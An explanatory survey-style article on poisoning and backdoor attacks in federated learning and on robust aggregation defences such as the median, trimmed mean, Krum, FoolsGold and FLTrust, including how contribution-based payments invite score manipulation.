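# Defences against poisoning in federated learning, and why payments based on client contribution are hard to secure

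## How federated learning works, how it is poisoned and why clients are paid

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) named the method and proposed it for phones. A keyboard app that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. Google has since used the method for its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

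The server sees what clients send but not the data behind it. This protects privacy, but it also leaves the server no direct way to check that a client has sent the honest result of its training. A dishonest client may want to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. If the federation pays clients according to how much they helped, a client may simply want to be paid more than its data is worth.

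### One training round

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server picks some clients and broadcasts the current parameters, wₜ, to them. Each client k then runs gradient descent on its own data: it adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers its loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are). It ends up with its own version of the model, wₖ, and uploads the difference, Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ, which is its update. The server aggregates the updates. Under the standard rule, FedAvg, it computes

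wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds and n is the total across the clients in the round. Three clients with 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The server then broadcasts wₜ₊₁ and the next round begins.

A client may pass over its data many times before it uploads anything. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg this way because phones have computing power to spare but communicate slowly. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a method that sends one gradient per round. Averaging separately trained networks can produce a bad model, as it did when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters. When both models started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower loss on the full dataset than either model alone. The broadcast at the start of each round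 gives every client the same starting parameters.

Because FedAvg takes a linear average, it doesn't limit how far one client can shift the shared model. A client with weight 0.1 that wants to shift the model by v can send its honest update plus 10v. The weights are also vulnerable, because a server that never sees the data usually has to trust the nₖ each client reports.

### A few companies or a billion phones

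The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) divides federations into cross-silo and cross-device. A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 clients, which are organisations such as hospitals or banks. The server can identify them, they are almost always online, and each can take part in every round. A cross-device federation draws on up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round and trains for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server does not address it by any identifier. In each round, 5% or more of the devices drop out before finishing.

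This matters for payment because a server must be able to recognise a client again to keep a record on it or pay it. Most of the work on scoring clients therefore concerns organisations. Another reason is that most clients' scores shrink towards zero as the federation grows, which is partly why *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) simulates only five clients.

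The other big difference between federations is how alike the clients' datasets are. If someone pooled all the examples and dealt them out to the clients at random, each client's local loss would equal, in expectation, the loss over all the data. This is the IID case (independent and identically distributed). Otherwise the data is non-IID, and a client's local loss can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the overall loss. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes skew in labels, features and quantity. One hospital might see mostly one disease, another might use an unusual scanner, and a third might have ten times as many patients as the rest.

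Most real federations have non-IID data, which makes them harder to defend. When data is IID, honest updates look alike, so an unusual one is suspicious. But when data is non-IID, a hospital that treats a rare disease also sends unusual updates, and a poisoner can hide among such clients. That hospital may also be the client the federation most wants to keep.

### Poisoning, and what the attacker can do

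Poisoning corrupts training through what clients contribute. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the local training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then follows the training protocol. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, since an attacker who can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced.

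Model poisoning can do much more damage than data poisoning. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tested both attacks on a federation that used plain averaging and was trained on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by only 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%.

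Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs or classes. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a trigger, which can be a natural feature, like stripes in the background of a photo of a car, or a mark the attacker adds to the image. A backdoored model can look normal on other inputs, so a server that checks only overall accuracy may never detect the backdoor. Byzantine clients, a term from distributed computing, are participants that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

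A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and controls. In the usual threat model for federated learning, the attacker controls some of the clients and decides what they send. It also sees the shared model, because the server broadcasts it to every client in the round. It can't tamper with the honest clients or their data, and the server follows the protocol. Other assumptions vary a good deal, especially about whether the attacker knows which defence the server uses and whether it can see the honest clients' updates.

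Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that only two of the possible combinations matter in practice. In one, the attacker corrupts data on many devices before training starts and never sees the model. In the other, the attacker fully compromises a few devices, reads the model during training and adapts. They also object to the share of clients that earlier work assumed an attacker could control, which was up to 25% for the leading attacks and up to 50% for many defences. For an app with about a billion installations, like Gboard, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

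That objection is much weaker for a federation of companies, where one dishonest member out of five is already 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call model poisoning unlikely there too, this time because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software. This is a decent argument against outsiders who break in, but it is less relevant to a member that decides to cheat. Whether a member would want to cheat depends on what the federation offers.

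### Why a federation scores its clients

Many federations reward clients only with the finished model. Others want to reward clients in proportion to their contributions, so the server must give each client a contribution score, a number meant to measure its value to the shared model. Some scoring methods compare a client's update with the combined update, while others estimate how much worse the model would be without that client.

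The simplest use of a contribution score is to divide money. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, give the example of several banks that train a model together and split the profit according to each bank's contribution. Scores can also help a federation choose its members and keep the good ones. Data is expensive to collect, and Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, warn that clients may leave if the reward doesn't match what they put in, which makes the model worse for everyone who stays. Paying cash requires a large budget and an agreed price for each unit of contribution. They propose rewarding clients with the model itself instead, giving better versions to those that contribute more.

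In *Why and how can the contributivity of a partner in a collaborative … project be assessed?*, Pignet argues that splitting a federation's proceeds equally would be unfair because the partners' datasets are rarely equivalent. Paying by the number of examples is not much better, since 10,000 photos of different cats are more useful for building a cat detector than 10,000 copies of one photo. Paying for variety also fails, because a dataset with random labels is extremely varied but makes the model worse. The score therefore has to depend on what the data does for the model, which the server has to infer from updates that the client itself supplies.

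Pignet wrote this at the Substra Foundation, a partner in MELLODDY, the best-known federation of business rivals. In this three-year project, launched in June 2019, ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests (assays). Owkin, which coordinated the project, describes the platform in *MELLODDY* (2020) as "co-opetitive", meaning that the partners both cooperate and compete. The companies treated their results as trade secrets because patents did not yet cover most of them. Hideyoshi Fuji of Astellas, one of the ten, said on MELLODDY's website that his company had at first doubted whether federated learning could protect such data.

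*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) explains that the platform dealt with this by splitting the neural network in two. All ten companies trained a common "trunk", which turns a chemical structure into general features, while each company kept a private "head" that predicted the results of its own assays. The server combined the trunk updates with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides each client's update and reveals only the sum. In MELLODDY, an extra mask that only the companies could remove hid even the sum from the server. Individual updates needed hiding because an attacker who had a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had used a given compound in training.

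The federated models were typically 4% better than models each company trained alone at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% better at estimating how active they were. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports overall gains for each of the ten companies.

But MELLODDY is not an example of payment by score. Oldenhof and colleagues report no such payments, and neither does the project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. According to Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019), the ten companies were themselves funding more than half of the €18.4 million budget. In return, each got a better model for its own assays. Oldenhof and colleagues treat scoring as something a consortium would need if it sold the model, and they describe private scoring as largely unexplored. Secure aggregation makes private scoring harder because it hides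 the individual updates that most scoring methods need.

Pejo and colleagues, who also use MELLODDY as their example, call fair and reliable scoring essential to the success of such a collaboration. That seems too strong for MELLODDY, which met its goals without paying by score. It is more plausible for a successor that earns revenue, and the final report included a plan for a fee-based service for the rest of the industry. Other drug-industry arrangements look more like barter. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes how Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through its TuneLab platform and in return trains those models on their data.

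### Two things to secure

MELLODDY's designers considered poisoning but set it aside. They reasoned that a company that needs a good model has no real incentive to tamper with training data, because doing so can reduce its own model's accuracy more than its partners'. They assumed instead that every partner would follow the protocol and at most try to learn the others' secrets.

This argument is sensible when the model is the only reward, but it fails once money depends on scores. Suppose five banks each have a score of 20 and share a profit of €10 million, so that each receives €2 million. One bank then finds a way to double its score without changing the model. It now receives €3.33 million, and the others get €1.67 million each. The cheating bank still has the good model, and it needs it, because the model earns the profit that the banks share.

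A federation that pays by contribution has two security goals. The model should stay accurate and free of backdoors, and the scores should reflect what clients actually contributed. Pejo and colleagues describe a rational attacker that weighs the quality of the model, its own score and the scores of others. A classic untargeted poisoner wants a worse model and ignores the scores, while a score manipulator may want a good model as much as any honest client does. Xu and colleagues explicitly require their attack to preserve the final model's performance, so that clients with poor data still receive a good model along with the extra reward.

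Some score manipulation may even help the model. If the server gives high scores to updates that lower the loss on its own test data, a client that crafts its update to maximise its score will also tend to lower that loss. Pejo and colleagues consider this an attack on the fairness of the rewards, not on the model, and concede that it can be hard to tell apart from legitimate, if unconventional, optimisation. Lowering an honest rival's score risks harming the model, because the score reflects real help to the model, which the attack may undo. The attacker they design to do this therefore looks for an update that lowers the rival's score while keeping the change in the shared model's loss within a small fixed limit.

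## Defences that compare clients' updates with one another

A server that holds no data of its own can still compare clients' updates with one another and limit the effect of any that look wrong. Most defences of this kind assume that honest clients are in the majority and send roughly similar updates, so they limit the effect of updates that lie far from the rest. FoolsGold, a well-known defence, instead limits the effect of updates that are too similar to one another.

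Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and an attacker proposes −10. The honest clients' average is 1.075, but the average of all five is −1.14, so the parameter moves the wrong way. FedAvg doesn't limit how far one client can shift the model, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that the same is true of every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights.

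### Median and trimmed mean

The median of the five values, the middle one in sorted order, is 1.0. Whatever number the attacker sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, because it always has two values on each side.

Real updates have millions of parameters, and vectors have no natural sorted order. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore analyse two rules that treat each parameter separately. Let n now stand for the number of clients, and let xᵢⱼ be the change that client i proposes to parameter j. The coordinate-wise median is

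gⱼ = median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ)

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter, a share β at each end, and averages the rest:

gⱼ = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) Σ xᵢⱼ, summed over the clients that remain for parameter j

With β = 1/5, the server drops the attacker's −10 and an honest client's 1.3, then averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which again gives 1.0. Whatever value the attacker sends, the result stays between 1.0 and 1.13.

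The trimmed mean works only if β is at least as large as the share of attackers, α, so the server needs an upper bound on α. The median needs no such estimate. But it has a slightly weaker guarantee when clients have little data. If each client has s examples, the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

- trimmed mean: α/√s + 1/√(ns)
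- median: α/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s

The term 1/√(ns) comes from finite data and would exist even without attackers. The term α/√s is the damage attackers can do. It shrinks as s grows, because honest clients with more data agree more closely, which makes malicious updates easier to distinguish from theirs. Yin and colleagues prove these rates for bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, and they show that no algorithm can beat the trimmed mean's rate. The median matches that rate once each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. These results assume IID data.

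To test the rules, Yin and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at random among 40 clients. Two clients trained on false labels, with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. Plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

Handling each parameter separately is riskier in a large model. The median may take one client's value for the first parameter and another's for the second, producing an update that no client proposed. If all we know about the honest updates is that their variance in any one direction is at most σ², both rules can have an error of order σ√(αd) in a model with d parameters, while the best possible error is of order σ√α, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). With a million parameters,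 the worst-case error is therefore about 1,000 times the best possible.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

The alternative is to compare whole updates. Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others protects against one attacker but not against two. The first attacker sends an enormous vector, which moves the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The second sends that average, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to everything, so the server picks it. The server could instead look for the most tightly packed group of n − f updates, where f of the n clients are attackers, but the number of groups to check grows exponentially.

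Blanchard and colleagues propose a cheaper rule called Krum, which ignores distant updates when it scores each one:

score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

The server then applies the single update with the lowest score. In the example, f = 1, so Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. It picks the update 1.0, which has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13, and −10 scores about 240.

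An attacker can still get its update chosen if it sends 0.95 instead of −10, because 0.95 scores only 0.005. But 0.95 is close to the honest updates, so the attacker achieves little. The proof that Krum is robust uses the same idea. A malicious update can be chosen only if no honest update has a lower score, so it must be close to the honest updates.

Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n the number of clients, so a federation of five can tolerate one attacker and one of 100 can tolerate 48. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and that their noise is small compared with the true gradient. The last condition fails late in training, when the gradient shrinks but the noise does not. Krum therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Within that region, attackers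 can exploit the noise to influence which update Krum selects.

Krum also wastes most of the clients' work, since it discards every update but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, Multi-Krum with m = 4 drops only −10 and returns 1.075, the average of the honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version, which runs Krum m times and removes the winner each time. They left a proof for the faster version, which computes the scores once, as an open problem. Practitioners adopted Multi-Krum anyway because it worked better than Krum, and a proof followed only in 2026.

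### How close a rule can get to the honest average

The 2026 proof builds on a definition from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let F be an aggregation rule, let S be any group of n − f clients, and let x̄ be the average of that group's updates. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every choice of S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summed over the clients in S

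The squared distance between the server's result and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the spread of those updates, so a smaller κ means a stronger guarantee. The inequality must hold for every S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

In the example, the honest updates have a spread of 0.022. The median differs from the honest average by 0.075, and the square of that is about a quarter of the spread. The plain average differs from the honest average by 2.2, and the square of that is 224 times the spread. The attacker can make this ratio arbitrarily large by sending more extreme values, so no finite κ works for plain averaging.

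No rule can tolerate attackers who make up half of the clients or more, because they could behave exactly like a second honest population and the server could not tell which group was honest. With fewer attackers, κ is still at least f/(n − 2f). Suppose that n − f clients send 0 and the other f send 1. If the clients that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest updates have no spread, so the rule has to output exactly 0. But the clients that sent 1 might be honest, and f of the clients that sent 0 might be the attackers. The honest average is then f/(n − f), and dividing the squared error of the output by the spread of the honest updates gives f/(n − 2f). This lower bound is 1/8 for ten attackers among 100 clients and 24.5 for 49 attackers.

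Allouah and colleagues show that the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit as long as attackers are clearly in the minority. The values of κ they give for Krum and the median stay at around 1 or above, up to constants, even with a single attacker among thousands of clients. For Krum, this is because it returns one client's update, which typically differs from the average by about as much as the updates differ from one another.

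None of these values depends on the number of parameters. They are consistent with the factor of 1,000 above because the spread in the definition adds up the variance of every parameter, so it grows with the size of the model.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. They give the first proof that κ* is finite for Multi-Krum in its usual one-pass form. For any f below n/2 and any m up to n − f,

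κ* ≤ ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · min{ (√2 + 1)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² }

The first term in the brackets, about 5.8, applies when m is small, including in Krum itself (m = 1). The second term applies when m is larger, and it falls as the server averages more updates.

They also prove lower bounds, by constructing inputs on which the rules do badly. With 100 clients and ten attackers, κ* is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. Multi-Krum's guarantee, the upper bound, is about 2.5 times better, but because the two ranges overlap, the bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum in the worst case. Multi-Krum's upper bound also stays above 1 however few attackers there are, so it is unclear whether Multi-Krum can match the trimmed mean when attackers are rare.

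The proof uses a slightly different version of the rule from the 2017 one. Bareilles and colleagues score each update against its n − f nearest updates, including itself, instead of the n − f − 2 nearest others. In the five-client example, Krum would then choose 1.1 instead of 1.0.

### The error that non-IID data leaves behind

Now suppose that the client that sent −10 is an honest hospital that treats a disease the others never see, and that the attacker is the client that sent 1.3. The server receives the same five numbers, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all still give 1.0, but the average of the honest clients' updates is now −1.75.

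No rule can be right in both cases, because the inputs are identical. The robustness guarantee still holds in the second case, but it is much weaker because the honest updates are so spread out. The result is off by 2.75, which is within the guaranteed bound.

The same problem limits how far training can get. Allouah and colleagues measure how much the clients' data differ by a number G². At any setting of the model's parameters, the honest clients' gradients have a spread of at most G² around their average. If the server uses a (f, κ)-robust rule for T rounds, and each honest client computes its gradient on all of its data, the final model satisfies

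‖gradient of the honest clients' average loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

where C depends on the starting model and on how smooth the loss is. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the left-hand side shows how far the model is from having finished training. More rounds shrink C/T, but they do nothing to 4κG². A better rule can reduce κ, but only so far. Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G². With IID data and full gradients, G is close to zero and this floor all but disappears.

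In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) divided MNIST among ten honest clients so that each held images of only one digit. They then added Sybils, which are several identities run by the same attacker. Multi-Krum removed honest clients and kept Sybils, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of Sybils. The honest updates were far apart because each client was training the model on a different digit, while the Sybils' updates were close together.

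In such a federation, removing one honest client can prevent the model from ever learning a digit. If the federation pays by contribution, that client may also lose its payment.

### Averaging over rounds and over neighbours

Honest updates differ for two reasons. Clients hold different data, and in each round they usually train on a small random sample of it. The second kind of difference is noise, which changes from round to round, so averaging over time can reduce it. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi recommend combining this idea, called worker momentum, with a way of clipping updates. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each client sends a running average,

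mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)gₜ

With μ = 0.9 and noise that is independent from round to round, the running average has about one-nineteenth of the noise variance of a single gradient, so an attacker has much less noise to hide in. But the hospital with the rare disease still looks unusual, because its data differs in the same way every round. Likewise, in the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the part of the error that comes from noise fades as training with momentum continues, while the part proportional to κG² remains. The method also needs clients that take part in many rounds, so it suits companies and hospitals better than phones.

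Allouah and colleagues propose another remedy, nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying any of the rules above, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself:

yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) Σ xⱼ, summed over the n − f updates closest to xᵢ

In the original example, mixing changes each honest update to the average of the four honest ones, 1.075, and changes −10 to −1.75. The median of the mixed values is therefore the honest average. If −10 came from the honest hospital, though, the result is as wrong as before.

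They tested mixing on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them attackers, and extremely non-IID data. The table shows each rule's accuracy under whichever of five attacks hurt it most. It also includes bucketing, an earlier remedy that puts the updates into random groups and averages each group before applying the rule. Without attackers, ordinary training reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
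|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Random guessing would get about 10%, so Krum on its own was useless against the worst attack. Mixing greatly improved all three rules, but their accuracy was still 19 to 28 percentage points lower than in training without attackers. These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform.

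Theory explains only part of the improvement, and the evidence for mixing at realistic attacker shares comes mostly from experiments. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing guarantees a new coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). This is much lower than κ when attackers are very rare, but with ten attackers among 100 clients, the bound for Krum goes from 6.6 to 6.7.

### Clients that are too alike

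All the rules so far fail if attackers outnumber honest clients, and an attacker who can create new accounts, called Sybils, may be able to gain that majority. In the one-digit-per-client federation, Fung and colleagues added Sybils that held pictures of the digit 1 labelled as 7. With one Sybil, the final model classified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, it classified 96% of them as 7s, because the Sybils outweighed the only honest client that held 1s.

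The defence they propose, FoolsGold, relies on the fact that Sybils push the model towards the same goal. Over many rounds, their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients, who hold different data. The server adds up each client's past updates to get a history Hᵢ, and compares every pair of clients by the cosine of the angle between their histories:

cᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖)

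Cosine similarity is 1 when two clients' update histories point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores magnitude, which Sybils could easily vary.

The server then turns these similarities into weights:

1. For each client i, it finds the highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ.
2. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. Fung and colleagues call this step pardoning. It protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil.
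3. It gives each client the weight αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
4. It replaces each weight with ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5 and cuts off the result at 0 and 1, which pushes most weights to one extreme or the other.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.4 to one of them. Pardoning reduces the 0.4 to 0.16, so the honest client starts with a weight of 0.84 and each Sybil with 0.02. The last two steps raise the honest client's weight to 1 and lower the Sybils' weights to 0.

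FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers and works better when there are more of them. It stopped an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest clients. Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to fully IID. With five Sybils, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of its targets in every case. Even clients with IID data sent updates that differed enough to be told apart from the Sybils', because they trained on different random samples. In most of these tests, they compared only the clients' updates from the current round, not their histories.

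FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. In one test on network traffic data, it mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice and penalised it. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining FoolsGold with a defence such as Multi-Krum. Sybils that know about FoolsGold can also make their updates look less alike, for example by adding random noise to one update and subtracting the same noise from another, so that it cancels when the server adds the two.

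FoolsGold also needs a lot of computation and memory in large federations. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store a model-sized vector for each client. A round with 5,000 phones would need about 12.5 million comparisons. If each phone takes part only once, FoolsGold has no history to compare.

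### Clustering

Clustering defences sort updates into groups and then decide which groups to trust. In principle, they can remove a whole group of colluding attackers while keeping a varied set of honest clients. The simplest ones use K-means, an algorithm that divides the updates into a preset number of groups, to form two groups and keep the larger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest updates when nobody is attacking, because the algorithm always forms two groups. It also fails when attackers are in the majority. Other defences use density-based clustering, which finds crowded regions without fixing the number of groups. But honest updates from non-IID data may be scattered, while coordinated attackers can submit updates that form a dense, trustworthy-looking cluster.

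Zhang and colleagues' own defence, EnCAgg, gets around this by assuming that the server already knows a few honest clients. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The server reduces every update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It sets a search radius from the distances between the known honest clients' updates, and groups together updates that lie within this radius of one another.
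3. It uses the known honest clients to identify the honest cluster and discards the other clusters. It keeps isolated updates for now, since they may come from honest clients with unusual data.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. The server then clusters again, and any isolated update that these points connect to the honest cluster is allowed back in.
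5. The server averages the original updates of the clients in the final cluster, ignoring dataset sizes because attackers could lie about them.

The tests of EnCAgg used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with 20 clients and three attacks that keep malicious updates close to honest ones. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and under the most damaging attack.

| Defence | No attack | Up to 10% attackers | Up to 60% attackers |
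|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 5.7% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 9.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 10.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 71.4% | 11.2% |
| K-means clustering (DPFLA) | 81.5% | 39.5% | 2.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

The median and trimmed mean, which had almost completely stopped the crude attack in the 2018 test, did no better here than plain averaging. The median also lowered accuracy by 20 points when nobody was attacking. When 10% of clients were attackers, EnCAgg was only slightly ahead of another clustering defence, FLGuardian, whose accuracy never fell below 80.0%. When 60% were attackers, FLGuardian's accuracy collapsed too.

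These results probably make EnCAgg look better than it would be in practice. The attackers chose at random in each round whether to attack or behave honestly, so malicious updates made up at most 60% of the total, and usually less. Zhang and colleagues also don't specify how they divided the photos among the clients, which makes it hard to judge how well EnCAgg performs on strongly non-IID data. The step meant to rescue unusual honest clients seems to matter little, since removing the artificial points in a test on news recommendations lowered performance by only about 0.1 points.

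The proof that no defence can withstand a majority of attackers applies only when the server knows nothing about who is honest. EnCAgg succeeds against a majority, but it needs at least two clients that the server can trust completely. A company that runs some of the clients itself could provide these, but competing banks that split their profits by contribution score would find it harder to agree on which clients to trust.

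## Defences that check updates against trusted data or past behaviour

Even if competing banks disagree about which members to trust, they might agree on a hundred clean examples. A server that trains on these examples can estimate the direction of an honest update, so it no longer needs most clients to be honest. A server without any data can instead compare each client's update with that client's past updates.

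Clean data is easy to collect for some tasks. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) note in *FLTrust* that a company can hire people to label a few digits, and that Google had its employees type on Gboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction. Clean data is harder to get for rare diseases or drug activity, where the federation exists to make use of the clients' private data.

### FLTrust

FLTrust calls the server's clean examples the root dataset. In each round, the server does the following:

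1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and gets its own update, g₀.
2. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, with negative values set to zero: TSᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · g₀ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)).
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: g = Σ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ.

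Take a model with two parameters, where the server's own update is (1, 0) and two of the four clients are attackers.

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Attacker | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Attacker | (6, −8) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

Plain averaging gives (−0.68, −1.85), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. FLTrust gives (0.83, 0). The first attacker has no effect, but the second still cancels the first honest client's entire contribution to the second parameter. An attacker whose update is less than 90° from the server's keeps some influence, though rescaling limits how much.

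Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust without each step, using non-IID handwritten digits. Without the cut-off at zero, accuracy was 72% when nobody attacked and at most 10% under every attack. Without rescaling, an attack that magnified malicious updates reduced accuracy to 6%. The clients' updates are also necessary, since a model trained on the root dataset alone reached only 79%, compared with 95% for FLTrust.

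On CIFAR-10, with 100 root examples and 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLTrust's accuracy never fell below 80%. Plain averaging without attackers reached 84%. Accuracy under the older rules fell to 28% for the trimmed mean, 18% for the median and 10% for Krum, each under the attack that hurt it most. A backdoor attack succeeded on 96% of its targets against the median and the trimmed mean, but on only 2% against FLTrust.

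FLTrust's proof holds for any number of attackers, because every update given any weight has the same length as the server's and points less than 90° away from it. The proof bounds how far the model remains from the best one after long training. This bound grows roughly with √(d/s), where d is the number of parameters and s the number of root examples. It doesn't improve when more honest clients join, and it guarantees very little for a large network with 100 root examples. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and IID data, so the case for FLTrust rests mainly on experiments.

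### When the root dataset is small, biased or known

Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 digit images and found that 100 were enough, with only slight gains beyond that.

Bias in the root dataset matters much more. The experiments also used root datasets in which one class was over-represented. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where each class would make up 10% of an unbiased root dataset.

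| Share of root examples from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

The 60% row is the most worrying. A server with that root dataset would see almost normal accuracy until somebody attacked.

A biased root dataset can also hurt honest clients. If the dataset contains no cases of a rare disease, an update from a hospital that treats the disease may be almost at right angles to the server's update, so that FLTrust gives it almost no weight. Median and Krum penalise clients for differing from the majority rather than from the server.

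Knowing the root dataset helped attackers little. The strongest attack in these tests, included in the results above, was designed against FLTrust by attackers who knew the server's update and every honest client's update in each round. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset itself. This is a concern when the members of a federation supply that dataset, since each could tilt it towards its own data.

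### Zeno and accuracy-based rejection

FLTrust looks at where an update points, whereas Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, look at what it does to the loss. Let w be the current parameters, uᵢ the gradient that client i sends, γ the step size and f the average loss on a few trusted examples. Zeno's score is

score(i) = f(w) − f(w − γuᵢ) − ρ‖uᵢ‖²

The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss, and the last penalises its size. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

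For example, let f(w) = w², w = 2, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01. An honest client sends the true gradient, 4, which lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56 and scores 1.28 after the penalty. An attacker that sends −4 raises the loss and scores −1.92. A client that sends 20 would reduce the loss to 0, but the penalty cancels the gain, so it scores 0. The score penalises large updates because they do more harm if the test is wrong, and honest updates can cancel small ones more easily.

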